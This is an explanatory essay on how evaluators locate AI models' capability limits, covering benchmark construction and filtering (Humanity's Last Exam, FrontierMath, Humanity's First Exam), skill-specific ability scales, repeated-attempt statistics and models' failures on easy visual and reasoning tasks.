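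These correlations partly reflect the range of models in the data. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Suppose models' general ability has a standard deviation of 2 logits, and their ability in each skill varies around that general level with a standard deviation of 0.7 logits. Any two skills would then have a correlation of 0.89. Among models released at about the same time, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.5 logits, and the correlation would fall to 0.34 even though each model's abilities were just as uneven.

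In this example, using general ability to predict the boundary in one skill gives a typical error of 0.7 logits. Using the skill's own results, with the 50 items per skill in the plan above, would reduce the error to 0.45. With fewer than about 20 items in a skill, general ability would predict the boundary better than the skill's own results. A suitably weighted average of the two would be more accurate than either, with an error of about 0.38 logits for 50 items. Testing a skill separately is therefore worthwhile when models are uneven enough across skills, and the test has enough items, for the unevenness to be detected.

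Some of the unevenness is shared by models from the same company. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scores that explain most of the variation. One general component accounted for about half of the variation. A second, of borderline statistical significance, combined strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude.

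The post offers two explanations for the general component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at the same time. The post treats the second component as weak evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models didn't become equally strong in mathematics. If developers have to improve each ability separately, a skill that no one has worked on could lag far behind the general index, and the benchmarks in the index might not test it.

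Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* estimates a model's capability from one domain's benchmarks, keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. A model with a general index of 155 but a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general index of 160. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest general index and led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering.

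### Separate scales for separate abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (final version in *Nature*, April 2026) distinguished abilities by what tasks require instead of how models' scores correlate. They treated two abilities as distinct if many tasks could demand a lot of one but little of the other, even if current models tend to have both. Of their 18 scales, 11 cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unfamiliar and how long a task is.

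The levels follow a rule of thumb that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 4 item, and about one in 10,000 a level 5 item. GPT-4o assigned the levels, and its agreement with the consensus of human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

Most items demand several abilities at once, so a failure could have more than one cause. To draw a model's success curve for one ability, the researchers therefore keep only items that demand no other ability at a higher level. They then fit a curve to the results and find the level at which the success rate falls to 0.5. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this level was 4.3. The estimate used 3,785 of the 16,108 items, leaving out about three quarters of the test.

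Unlike an average score, this boundary doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues calculate that repeating the level-5 items 500 times would lower the model's average score from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability estimate at 4.3.

Boundaries above level 5 are less certain. The test has few items that hard, and the best models still solve many of them. To make each curve fall eventually, the researchers add an artificial point with a success rate of 0 at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. The estimated boundary for the strongest models therefore depends partly on an assumption about levels the test doesn't reach.

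The results for 15 models support separate boundaries for knowledge and reasoning. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step did better on the reasoning scales, and some of these gains appeared even in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Differences in what benchmarks require can also explain scores that look contradictory. One DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 61.8% on the easier half of the competition set OlymMATH, and 13.3% on its harder half. The science test GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, but the model scored lower on it, at 59.1%, because the test also requires specialised knowledge.

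Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether the scales can predict success on individual items by training a simple statistical predictor on the demand levels. Its score is how often it gives a randomly chosen solved item a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text matched it on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, gives an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to be the same measure, on which the predictor scores 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models, rather than the share of correct predictions.

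It is still unclear how many of the 18 scales a test needs. The 2025 preprint reported that six of them predicted success about as well as the full set, but the *Nature* version concludes that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. Two 2023 studies cited in the *ADELE technical blog* also disagree, with one finding three underlying abilities in language models and the other only one.

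A test with many scales may not need a huge number of items, because one item can provide evidence about several abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues removed items with redundant combinations of demands and got nearly the same ability profiles from the rest. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of demand ratings to choose small subsets of benchmarks.

### Searching a broad test for weak skills

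An evaluator who doesn't know which skills to separate can derive them from the benchmark's items. In *EvalTree* (2025), a language model describes the capability that each item tests. The method converts these descriptions into numerical vectors, which place similar capabilities close together, and repeatedly divides the items into smaller groups. A language model then summarises what each group has in common. This produces a tree that runs from the whole benchmark down to single items and shows the tested model's performance at every branch. The tree might show that a model with a good score in mathematics is weak at one type of geometry problem.

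As with the ten-item combinations above, a tree has so many smaller branches that some will look weak by chance. EvalTree also uses only the items already in a benchmark, so it can't reveal a weakness in a skill that those items don't test.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) instead uses one model to generate new tasks for another and assess the answers automatically. This method found both surprising abilities and unexpected failures in GPT and Llama models. Human reviewers of the GPT-4o tasks found most of them coherent and largely agreed with the automatic marking, though it was slightly too generous. Generous marking hides some failures, which is a particular drawback when searching for weak skills.

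An evaluator can use a broad search to decide where to concentrate the remaining runs. With 4,000 runs, the evaluator could test each of 1,000 items once, then use the other 3,000 runs on the ten weakest combinations of skill and difficulty. That would allow 30 more attempts at each of the 100 items in those combinations, enough to estimate an item's pass rate with a standard error of 0.09 if the true rate is 0.5. If new items were easy to produce, the evaluator could instead use those runs to try 300 new items per combination once each. Repeating the old items shows which ones the model fails consistently, while new items show whether the weakness extends to other tasks of the same kind. In either case, the evaluator should leave the first pass out of the final estimate, because the combinations were chosen for their low scores and some of those scores were low by chance.

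## How do designers look for the hardest tasks a model can solve?

To find the hardest task a model can solve, designers need both tasks it can solve and harder tasks it can't. Tasks that the strongest models can't solve are scarce and expensive because only experts can write them and check the answers. Designers can collect many questions and keep only those that current models fail, or they can ask experts to write problems at set levels of difficulty.

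### Filtering against models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a prominent test of the first kind. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it because leading models had scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each question that contributors submitted on several leading models, and sent the ones the models failed to expert reviewers. The models failed about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, and 2,500 of those 13,000 made it into the test.

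After the release, the organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, reports that the organisers used search-enabled models from OpenAI and Perplexity for this step and replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool.

Filtering out the items that models solve still leaves some easy ones, because a model sometimes fails an item it usually gets right. Suppose a designer has 100 candidate items at each of the five Rasch difficulties used earlier. One filter model of ability 0 attempts each item once, and the designer keeps the items it fails. A stricter designer keeps only the items that four such models all fail in independent attempts.

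| Difficulty (logits) | Candidates | Kept after one model fails | Kept after all four models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | 100 | 27 | 1 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 6 |
| 1 | 100 | 73 | 29 |
| 3 | 100 | 95 | 82 |

If the single filter model retook the 250 items it had just failed, it would score about 29%. On the stricter test of 118 items, any of the four models would score about 13%. A low score soon after a filtered test's release can therefore come mostly from items that the filter models failed by bad luck.

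The filter is even less informative at the upper end. Four models of ability 0 will all fail the same item about 82% of the time if its difficulty is 3, and nearly every time if its difficulty is 10, so their failures tell the designer almost nothing about which of the two items is harder. The difficulty of the hardest items depends on what contributors can write and reviewers can check. The test begins just above the level of the filter models, but the way it is built gives little information about where a stronger model will stop succeeding.

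Filtering makes a test better at separating strong models. A model of ability 4 would score 93% on the original 500 candidates and 80% on the stricter test, but its lead over a model of ability 0 would grow from 43 to 67 percentage points.

### From 8% to 74% on HLE

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on HLE in the original paper, and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues say the filtering partly caused these low scores. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The early models worked without tools, so better access to information and computation may explain part of the rise.

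If HLE followed the Rasch model and all its questions were equally hard, a rise from 8% to 74.2% would require a gain in ability of about 3.5 logits. If the questions varied in difficulty, the gain would have to be larger, because each increase in ability would move the average score less. HLE doesn't sort its questions into levels of difficulty, so the score can't be used to calculate how much larger. The score also doesn't locate Claude Fable 5.2's limit, because the quarter of questions the model failed could be slightly harder than the others, far beyond its abilities, or faulty.

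The makers of HLE have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That leaves room to measure improvement, but it is far above the low scores of early 2025.

Designers could bring scores back down by filtering again, keeping only the questions that today's models fail. Scores on the new test wouldn't be comparable with the old ones, and faulty questions would make up a larger share of it. If 5% of HLE's questions had wrong answers in the answer key and Claude Fable 5.2 failed all of them, they would make up about 19% of the questions it fails. Each round of filtering therefore makes expert review more important.

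### Tiers of difficulty set by experts

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, groups problems into tiers by the level of mathematics they require. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes FrontierMath's four tiers. Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, but allows more advanced methods. Tier 2 is at the level of upper graduate courses, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research questions that doctoral students meet early on. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, when reasoning models were catching up with the first three. Most of its problem writers are professors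 and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field, then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after a review found errors in many problems. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Twelve of the 338 problems are public, including two in Tier 4. Standard scores use only the private problems, so the Tier 4 score is based on 41. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days.

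Scores rose quickly in every tier. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. When Tier 4 launched, the best score on it was about 5%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4 on the original version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 when Epoch AI tested it on the corrected version.

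In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. The unrounded figure, 97.6%, corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. GPT-6 Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before. The hardest FrontierMath problem that models have solved is now the hardest one in the test, so it no longer marks the limit of what they can do. The FrontierMath project also includes a separate set of problems that mathematicians haven't solved.

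### Hardest for people or hardest for models?

FrontierMath's tiers rank problems by human difficulty, but models have solved some research-level problems in Tier 4 before many problems in lower tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of three models from 2025, reports that AI systems had by then solved nine Tier 4 problems at least once. GPT-5 Pro solved one of them in both of its runs, although no other model had ever solved it. At about the same time, 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 remained unsolved in every run Epoch AI had collected.

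That comparison has a serious weakness because many of the 125 unsolved problems may have been faulty rather than hard. The later review led Epoch AI to correct 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and remove five. Claude Fable 5's results on the corrected version are better evidence. Judging by its scores, it solved about 36 Tier 4 problems and failed about 37 problems from Tiers 1–3. Chance accounts for some of this pattern. The standard error of its Tier 4 score is about 5 percentage points, so the model may do somewhat worse on Tier 4 than on the lower tiers. But a large difference is unlikely, and the tiers poorly predict which problems this model will fail.

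One reason is that a model may not solve a problem in the way its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. QbitAI reports that Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. An expert rates a problem by the difficulty of the solution they have in mind, but a model with access to more of the literature may find an easier one.

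To locate a capability boundary, a designer should prefer model difficulty, because pass rates fall more steadily along that scale. But models' results can't rank the items that every model fails, so expert ratings are the best available guide to them. Once models begin to solve those items, their results can replace the ratings. Human difficulty remains useful for describing what a model can do in terms people understand, even when models' pass rates don't follow it closely.

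### More attempts, more tools, more computing

The hardest solved item is a maximum over all attempts, so further attempts can raise its difficulty on either scale but never lower it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) measured this effect with 32 runs of GPT-5 on the original Tiers 1–3. It also included 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web. The table shows the share of problems each system solved at least once.

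| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

GPT-5 was slightly ahead on a single run, but ChatGPT Agent was ahead from four runs onwards. The number of attempts therefore affects which system appears to have the higher limit. ChatGPT Agent also solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch AI's collection had solved, probably because it could search the web.

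Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems than the one before. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however many runs it had. To check this, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no system had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

A model that fails a problem 132 times may still be able to solve it, because 132 failures are compatible with any pass rate up to about 2%. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem that requires ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The pass rate is (½)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, so the model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. It would have an 88% chance of failing 132 times in a row.

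Epoch AI combined all the runs of all the systems and found that they had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It estimated a ceiling of 70% for the models of the time. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in ordinary testing. Better models account for much of the difference, but the original ceiling also reflected the faulty problems. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, while the later review addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark.

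Using more computation on each attempt can raise a model's score as much as giving it more attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses more computation, solved 38% of the original Tier 4 problems in a single run. The standard GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, took ten runs to solve the same share at least once. In one of those runs, it solved a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro and all earlier models had failed.

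Limits on the length of an attempt also affect scores. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 with a limit of 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and 29% with a limit of 1 million. But it had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of problems, so chance probably explains part of the gain. A claim about the hardest task a model has solved should therefore state the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

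### Choosing the best model and the best answer

Designers can also search for a maximum across models. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on every item in 16 benchmarks. They wanted to know how well the models could do as a group if someone chose the right one for each item.

Their method corrects two opposite biases. A single run of a single model understates what the group can do, because different models solve different items and a model that fails once may succeed on another try. But picking the model with the best observed results on each item overstates it, because some models will have done well by luck. If p is a model's true pass rate on an item and p̂ is the rate observed in ten runs, the group's true score is the highest p among the models on each item, averaged over all items.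 The naive estimate averages the highest p̂ instead.

The second bias can be large. Suppose all 21 models have a true pass rate of 50% on an item. Choosing between them can't raise that rate, but if each model is run ten times, the highest observed pass rate will be about 79% on average. Fowler and colleagues estimated the bias by calculating how the naive score falls as the number of runs rises from one to ten, then extending that curve to an unlimited number of runs. The extension is uncertain with only ten runs, so they also checked the method on simulated data where they knew the true value.

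The bias was small on most of the benchmarks because models tend to pass an item on nearly all runs or fail it on nearly all of them. The naive method gave an average score of 89.4%, compared with 88.8% after correction. The gap was larger on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where the naive method gave 53.6% instead of 49.1%.

Choosing the best model for each item reduced the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. Choosing the best answer after seeing ten from every model reduced it by 82%. These averages weight each benchmark's relative reduction equally, even where the best single model already made few errors. On HumanEval-X for Python, an improvement in score from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction in errors. The change in average scores was smaller.

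| Method | Average score | Average reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | none |
| Best model for each item | 88.8% | 54% |
| Best of one answer from every model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Best of ten answers from every model | 95.2% | 82% |

If the errors are averaged first, the best choice of model removes 36% of them and the best choice among all the answers removes 73%.

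The largest reduction requires 210 answers to every item and costs, on average, about 55 times as much as the best single model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for computer agents, the score rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, while the cost per task rose from $2.61 to almost $123. Fowler and colleagues believe a more efficient method, such as stopping at the first correct answer, would cost much less.

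For the choice among answers, the study assumes a free and perfect judge. An item counts as solved if any of the answers is correct, so the chance of solving it with k answers from each model is

P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p₁)^k × (1 − p₂)^k × … × (1 − p₂₁)^k

where p₁ to p₂₁ are the models' pass rates on the item. This is pass@k extended to a group of models. It shows that a correct answer was somewhere in the pile, but not that anyone could have picked it out.

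On multiple-choice tests, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. When 21 models each answered GPQA Diamond once, at least one model got each question right. But these science questions have four options each, so 21 independent random guesses would include the right one 99.8% of the time. FrontierMath largely avoids this problem because its answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

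How much of the gain users can achieve depends on how easily they can check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can run many candidate programs and keep one that passes. On MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations, the score rose from 70.5% to 96.6% with ten answers from every model. But a doctor who received 210 conflicting answers to one of these questions might have to do the calculation to know which to trust.

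## How do designers look for the easiest tasks a model fails?

Easy tasks take little effort to write, and almost anyone can check the answers, but easy tasks that a strong model fails are hard to find. If a model fails one easy question in 1,000, a designer who writes questions at random needs about 700 of them for an even chance of seeing a failure. Designers can test many items across the whole range of difficulty and examine the easy end, or they can concentrate on the kinds of question that models have failed before.

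### Errors at the easy end of the scale

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) used the first approach. The researchers tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project, all released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science questions and practical changes to text, such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. The researchers wrote the instructions for each kind of task in 15 natural wordings and averaged the results.

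To compare such different tasks, they built a scale of human difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people likely to fail. For most tasks they chose a measurable feature, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carries in a sum, and calibrated it against a survey. Unscrambling "efe" is rated 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 is rated 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" is rated 50. These values reflect what people, mostly non-experts, expected, so small differences mean little.

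Models generally did worse on items that people find harder, but they also made errors on the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 got almost all the easier questions right.

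The Rasch model can't describe this pattern, because it makes the pass rate approach 1 as items get easier. A simple extension adds an upper limit, u:

P(success) = u / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If u is 0.9, the model fails at least a tenth of its attempts on even the easiest items, and its chance of passing any item four times in a row is at most 0.66. Greater ability would raise its scores on hard items but would not remove its errors on easy ones.

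The researchers drew the sums and anagrams largely at random, without first checking which ones models failed. So the error rates measure how often these models failed easy items of those kinds, though real users may send a different mix of requests.

A second survey tested whether people notice the errors by asking them to judge whether models' answers were right. Participants often accepted wrong answers, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Newer models also gave wrong answers in many cases where older ones had given no usable answer, which made their failures harder to spot.

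None of the 32 models used tools or the long step-by-step reasoning that has since become standard. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the problem persisted in newer models, but not how common it was.

### Trick questions and SimpleBench

SimpleBench takes the second approach. It consists of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. People without specialist knowledge did better on it than the models of the time. According to Epoch AI's page on the test, *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and the reported score is the average of five runs.

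Models have nearly caught up with people on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 76.4%, and Claude Fable is now the top model at 81.9%. The human average is 83.7%, but it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions. With 213 questions, Claude Fable's score has a standard error of up to 2.6 percentage points, so the 1.8-point gap is too small to show that people still do better.

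The average doesn't show how consistently Claude Fable solves each question. The standard instructions include a hint to pick the most realistic answer, which may raise its score. A user who asks the same question without that hint might see more errors.

### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam (HFE), which Google released in November 2026, measures consistency directly. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social media posts showing leading models failing elementary tasks. The failures fell into five broad areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise.

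The researchers then assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. Many prompts combined several skills, so the researchers couldn't tell from a wrong answer which skill had failed. They labelled the skills and grouped them into 23 narrower abilities, such as counting objects or identifying colours.

For each ability, the designers wrote prompts, called seeds, that had not appeared online. Each seed had to target a single ability. The task and the failure had to be easy to explain (simplicity), people had to be able to solve the task with common sense or perception alone (relatability), and a failure had to look absurd in a model that can do much harder things (shock value).

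Each seed also had to make at least one of five models err at least once in four runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This filter is much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which kept questions that leading models failed. If each of the five models had a 99% pass rate on a seed, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one error in the 20 runs. At a 95% pass rate, the chance would be 64%.

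In May and June 2026, this process produced 321 seeds. The finished test has 136 families of four related prompts, or 544 prompts, covering 20 of the 23 abilities. Some abilities have few families. Reasoning about causes has only two, too few for a reliable score on that ability alone, while following constraints has 13. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 432 of the prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers.

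Reviewers apply each criterion as a yes-or-no judgment about what people find easy. HFE can therefore show that a model fails tasks below a rough level of human difficulty, but it can't identify the easiest task the model fails, because it doesn't rank the tasks that meet the criteria. The graded scale that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues used is better suited to finding that task.

### An example from the test

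One public prompt shows a neon sign with five words. The model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Several models from different companies got it wrong.

To answer, a model must read the words in the right order, find the third letter of each and identify its colour. A mistake on any letter makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model handles each letter correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would have a 95% chance of answering correctly once, and an 82% chance of doing so four times in a row. If it ran each prompt in a family of four such prompts four times, it would have only a 45% chance of getting every answer right.

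Kelly and colleagues classify the task as colour identification, but a model could identify colours correctly and still give the wrong answer because it picked out the second letter instead of the third. Even a carefully written prompt may require more than one skill, so the category of a failed item is only a first guess at the cause.

### Family pass@4 and family pass^4

HFE extends pass@k and pass^k from single items to families of prompts. Family pass@4 is the lenient measure, which a model passes if it answers correctly at least once in repeated attempts. Family pass^4 requires 16 correct answers, one for each of the family's four prompts on each of four runs.

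The table shows how demanding that is if every answer has the same independent chance of being right.

| Pass rate on each answer | Four correct in a row | Sixteen correct in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including smaller and faster ones. The top five got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try and reached 100% on family pass@4, so they got at least one answer right in every family. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The difference between the two family measures was 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the worst.

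Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. With 136 families of prompts, the leading score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences between models with adjacent ranks could be due to chance. The researchers resampled whole families to calculate confidence intervals, because models tend to pass or fail prompts in the same family together.

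The top five models' errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. A model with a 97% pass rate and evenly spread, independent errors would fail 39% of the families, but the top five failed only about 14% on average, or 19 of the 136. If about 3% of all their answers were wrong, about a fifth of their answers within those families were wrong. This looks more like a set of specific weaknesses than like the small risk of error on every easy task that the formula with an upper limit describes.

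### What repeats and variants add

Running each prompt several times distinguishes consistent failures from occasional ones, both on single items and within a family. A model that gets 12 of the 16 answers right may have failed one prompt on all four runs, or failed each of the four prompts once. It fails the family under family pass^4 in both cases, so only the individual answers show whether its failures are consistent or occasional.

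Variants also show whether a failure extends beyond one picture or one wording. If a model miscounts the mugs in one photograph but counts objects correctly in three similar ones, something unusual in that photograph may have caused the error. If it miscounts in all four, it probably has a wider counting problem. Variants make memorised answers less useful too, because a model that has memorised one answer still has to solve the other prompts.

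Faulty questions matter more under the strict rule, because one wrong entry in the answer key is enough to make a model fail a whole family. The rule also makes it harder to compare models with people. Someone who answers 98% of easy questions correctly would have only a 72% chance of getting 16 right in a row, so a fair human baseline would have to apply the same rule.

### Easy failures exist, but how common are they?

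HFE shows that leading models still fail some tasks that people find easy. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the designers chose the seeds partly because they caused failures. The finished test could look the same whether the designers found 321 suitable seeds among 1,000 candidates or among 100,000, although easy failures would be 100 times rarer in the second case.

How often a user sees these failures also depends on what they ask. If 1% of a user's questions resembled those in HFE and a model got 3% of those wrong, these failures would affect only three in 10,000 of the user's questions. Someone who mostly asked a model to count objects in photographs would see many more. To measure how common easy failures are, a designer would have to test a random, unfiltered sample of questions from real use, which would require far more questions for each failure found.

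Selection also makes the scores hard to compare with those in the 2024 study. The top five models on HFE each answered at least 96% of the questions correctly, even though the questions were chosen because models had failed them. No LLaMA model in the 2024 study reached 60% on the study's easiest items, which were not chosen that way. The tasks differ, so the size of the improvement is unclear, but the selection in HFE should make the newer models look worse. Leading models therefore very likely fail easy questions much less often now than those earlier models did.

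Google is already looking for more failures. Rojas reports that a public contest on the data science platform Kaggle, which runs until December 15, offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Such a contest is an efficient way to find new weaknesses, but as with the original search, the number of failures found depends on how hard people look.

### Most of the remaining errors are visual

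Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on HFE. According to Rojas, these included mistakes about position, direction or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). The high share of visual errors is partly due to HFE's design, because 316 of its 544 prompts include an image. But image prompts still produced at least about twice as many errors per prompt as text prompts.

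Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because extra reasoning can correct a faulty calculation, but a model that has misread an image will keep reasoning from the wrong information.

A harder visual test gave a similar result. The Russian technology outlet iXBT describes a benchmark of 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap, in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). People scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The researchers attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to errors in visual perception and 5% to errors in reasoning. More computation didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy, and cropping the images to imitate focused attention had little effect.

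Models can also be weak at whole types of visual task. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* (2026) covers BabyVision, a set of 388 visual tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and adults scored 94.1%. On a smaller version, most leading models did worse than the average three-year-old. When models fail this many items, designers can find examples without searching social media.

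Some visual skills have improved quickly, however. In a test by Epoch AI, models compare photographs of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture with the official instructions and identify the mistake. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026). The models could enlarge the photographs and run Python code. Human and model difficulty again differed, as IKEA's own complexity rating didn't clearly predict which furniture was hard for the models. The camera angle and how well the mistake was hidden mattered more.

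### Do easy failures matter?

People disagree about how much these failures matter in practice. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) compares them to human cognitive biases, which lead people to answer too quickly. One example is a model that recommends walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. The author thinks such failures are getting harder to find and suspects they have limited practical relevance, because a model that makes such a mistake during a larger task will probably notice and correct it. They would still be useful as evidence against claims that AI never makes mistakes.

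Kelly and colleagues argue that companies can use models for many automated, urgent or critical tasks only if they are confident the models will succeed every time. Inconsistent results also make it hard for people to know which tasks they can safely hand over.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many errors a model catches. Suppose a task has n steps, the model makes an error on a share e of them, and it catches and fixes a share c of its errors. If the steps are independent and any remaining error spoils the result, then

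P(task succeeds) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

On tasks with 50 steps and an error rate of 3% per step, the model would complete 22% if it caught none of its errors, 47% if it caught half, and 86% if it caught nine in ten. If only five of the 50 steps could go wrong, at the same 3% rate, it would complete 86% even without catching any errors.

There is better evidence that models can correct themselves on text than on images. Extra reasoning reduces errors on text and symbolic tasks, and a model that usually gets a question right can often fix an occasional error by trying again. With a pass rate of 0.8, a majority vote over five independent attempts would be right 94% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. With a pass rate of 0.3, the correct answer would win a majority only 16% of the time. A model that consistently misreads an image is unlikely to fix its answer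 by checking it, unless it can examine the image in a better way.

People don't reliably catch the rest. In the 2024 study, participants accepted many wrong answers, including on questions they considered easy. The study tested older models, and trained staff with time to check might do better. But the result weakens the case for treating failures on easy tasks as harmless whenever a person is supervising.

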